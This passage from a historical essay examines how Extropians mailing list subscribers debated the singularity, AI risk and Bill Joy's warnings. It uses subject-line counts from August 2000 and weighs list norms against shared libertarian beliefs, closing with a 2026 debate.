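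Hanson questioned whether faster computers would bring the explosive progress that Vinge expected. He argued that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers had also become much faster during the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Finney suggested that computers might simply not have been powerful enough yet. Hanson answered that even if growth came to depend entirely on total computing power, output might double every two years, or grow about 41 per cent a year. That would be far above anything in history, but he was not sure it was as fast as Vinge meant.

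But people kept discussing their own ideas of the singularity instead of Vinge's. On 11 September Hanson wrote that he should probably stop answering Yudkowsky, whose theory was different, and offered to return to it in a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see the problem. Vinge then reduced his claim to saying that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. "O.K. Uncle," Hanson wrote. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific theory to defend, but Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

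The discussion was unfocused despite careful comments and an editor, because its subject was too loosely defined. The two-week argument was mostly about how soon and how fast things would change. Eleven weeks later, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed what a superhuman mind would want. They had no editor, but their point of disagreement was more clearly defined.

The edited format helped the exchange survive. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) republished comments from it across 24 pages of *The Transhumanist Reader*. The December messages come closer to the later debate about AI safety, but nobody is known to have reprinted them. Towards the end of the two weeks, Hanson asked in *Singularity* (1998) why he could find no coherent analysis, approved by an editor, of the strong version of the idea. He and Yudkowsky had also begun to disagree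 about whether AI would advance through a few big breakthroughs or many small insights. They debated the speed of AI self-improvement again online in 2008 and in person in 2011, and a book later collected the debates.

### Counting subjects in August 2000

These threads are some of the best known, so they may not represent what subscribers usually discussed. As a rough check, the table sorts the subject lines in the archive's index for August 2000, which has about 350 different ones across 1,633 messages. It sorts them by wording alone, with doubtful cases under "everything else".

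| Subject | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI, robots, uploading and the singularity | about 20 | 6% |
| Dangers of technology, and campaigns against it | about 15 | 4% |
| Politics, law, privacy and copyright | about 40 | 11% |
| Everything else | about 275 | 79% |

Subject lines about politics and law slightly outnumber those in the two technology groups combined. "Everything else" is mostly science news, medicine, space, jokes and a long conversation about people's names. Changing a subject line slightly creates a new entry, so some threads appear several times. Merging the obvious variants leaves about 15 threads on AI, seven on dangers and 30 on politics.

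None of the titles about AI mentions danger. Nine of the roughly 15 lines about dangers concern genetically modified crops, and six of those belong to one thread about Jeremy Rifkin's call for a worldwide moratorium. Others have titles like "Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again" and "Luddite Call to Action". Judging by these titles, subscribers more often saw technological risk presented as their opponents' concern than as their own.

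The count has serious limits. *Extropians*, the month's index page, lists each subject once, whether it drew one message or a hundred. A title is also a poor guide to what people wrote under it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about human extinction in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?", which this method would have counted under AI, not danger. One month may also be atypical, and by August 2000 people could discuss superintelligence on SL4 instead. A better count would use the messages themselves. The searchable archive described in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* now tags each message by keyword and has grown to about 256,000 messages over 20 years, including those from the successor list.

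### How far the list's norms explain this

While the list was still running, subscribers disagreed about how seriously its members took catastrophic risks. In January 2002 James Hughes, a critic of the list's politics, asked for comments on his essay about transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. He had written that Extropians discussed catastrophic risks only occasionally and generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth taking. Yudkowsky replied that the archive contradicted this, and cited a debate on defences against runaway nanotechnology in which he claimed to have been the most worried person. Hughes's description fits most of the replies to Joy, but not the exchanges with Bostrom and den Otter, in which nobody treated human extinction as unlikely or easy to prevent.

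The subscribers' tolerance for strange claims probably helped AI risk get early attention. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept the death of humanity, and Bostrom answered him with an argument about resources and insurance. In many other places a remark like that would have ended the conversation. Four months later Yudkowsky barred his own Singularitarian list from debating whether the singularity was desirable, so a stricter forum with some of the same people could easily have missed the argument. Tolerance made the discussion possible, but it took place because several subscribers already thought superintelligence was likely.

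ExI's old rule against debating the basics may have taught people to put the burden of proof on anyone who questioned technological progress. More's complaint that Joy had not read the earlier work resembles the advice ExI gave newcomers in 1996. Finney also wrote that Joy needed a much better explanation because he wanted to change the course of the world economy. However, ExI decided in 1998 to allow debate about the basics on the main list, so by 2000 putting the burden of proof on critics was at most a habit. Bostrom had also questioned the pace of progress, and nobody told him to read the earlier work first.

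Finney's demand was reasonable, since a policy that requires greater sacrifices needs a stronger case. The same standard applies to anyone who proposes to build a machine that might kill everyone. Hughes and Bostrom pressed Yudkowsky for his reasons, but the people who joined Clark's thread did not ask what evidence would justify building one.

The volume of messages affected who took part. Smith, the person most sympathetic to Joy, read the archives instead of subscribing. Probably few people had time to read den Otter's and Yudkowsky's 5,000-word messages, which may be why so few joined in. But Bostrom still got several detailed replies in a week. Volume also can't explain why nearly all the regulars who read Joy disagreed with him, unless people who would have agreed had already left. Nobody recorded the opinions of the people who left.

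There is more evidence of distrust of authority. In *The future doesn't need us*, Steve Pruitt (2000) wrote that he rarely posted but was afraid the essay would become a "marketing slick" for "the statist crowd". In *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, T0Morrow (2000) objected that Joy misunderstood spontaneous order, because Joy had told an interviewer that people designed the American economic system. Even den Otter, who wanted to curb AI research because it might kill him, specified that he did not mean by law. Most subscribers wanted less government and less regulation, so anyone who favoured regulation would have had to defend both.

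The subscribers' objections to regulation were not necessarily wrong. Kurzweil and Vinge raised similar problems with enforcement, though they accepted that people should give up some technologies. But distrust of the state made it easy for subscribers to find a flaw in Joy's remedy without looking for a better remedy.

Bostrom's and Joy's cases differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of this distrust. Bostrom wanted engineers to design AI more carefully, while Joy wanted people to stop. Bostrom was also a regular who could answer his critics, and ExI's rules protected him from insults. Joy did not take part, so nobody enforced a rule against calling him senile. Being present probably matters a good deal, since Yudkowsky spent three weeks on SL4 arguing with Hibbard about his case for regulating AI.

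### Shared beliefs as a rival explanation

The norms may have mattered less than who subscribed. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) traced the movement to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and its militant libertarianism. Ben Goertzel noted in *The Extropian Creed* that official doctrine ruled out socialist Extropians. People who joined because they expected technology to save them from death would have disliked Joy's essay whatever the list's rules.

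The response in Wired supports this explanation. Its readers saw the same essay that spring, and most of the letters it printed were favourable. The editors chose which letters to print, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference is large. ExI's formal response is better evidence because it came from the same group of people in a different format. More had nearly two months to write his essay, without the pressure of heavy incoming mail or a quarrelsome thread, and he reached much the same verdict as the people who had replied to Clark overnight.

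Shared beliefs only partly explain which ideas got a hearing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expected superintelligence but disagreed about whether people should try to control it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for more than a decade over how quickly it would arrive. Outsiders got the least patient answers on the subjects where subscribers agreed most, the value of progress and the danger of state power. Within those limits subscribers disagreed freely, which gave the norm of open argument a role in their discussions.

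Beliefs and norms are also hard to separate because each helps to produce the other. ExI's officers wrote the rules to suit people who shared their outlook, and a reader who found the replies to Joy contemptuous had a reason not to join. If several such readers stayed away, the next critic would have met an even more uniform audience. The hostile replies would then be explained by a membership that earlier replies had partly shaped.

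More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated online in January 2026, without list rules or a daily flood of messages. According to Mindplex, whose writer supports rapid AI development, More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, because ageing will kill everyone now alive unless somebody stops it. When he argued with Bostrom in 1998, Yudkowsky had mentioned the 150,000 people who die each day. He now argued that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

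Yudkowsky also proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. That is a far more drastic use of state power than anything Finney objected to in Joy's essay. The writer thought the participants were discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s, and More's answers had changed little. Yudkowsky had read the same list, with the same rules and libertarian members, but he ended up asking governments to stop the technology he had once wanted to speed up.
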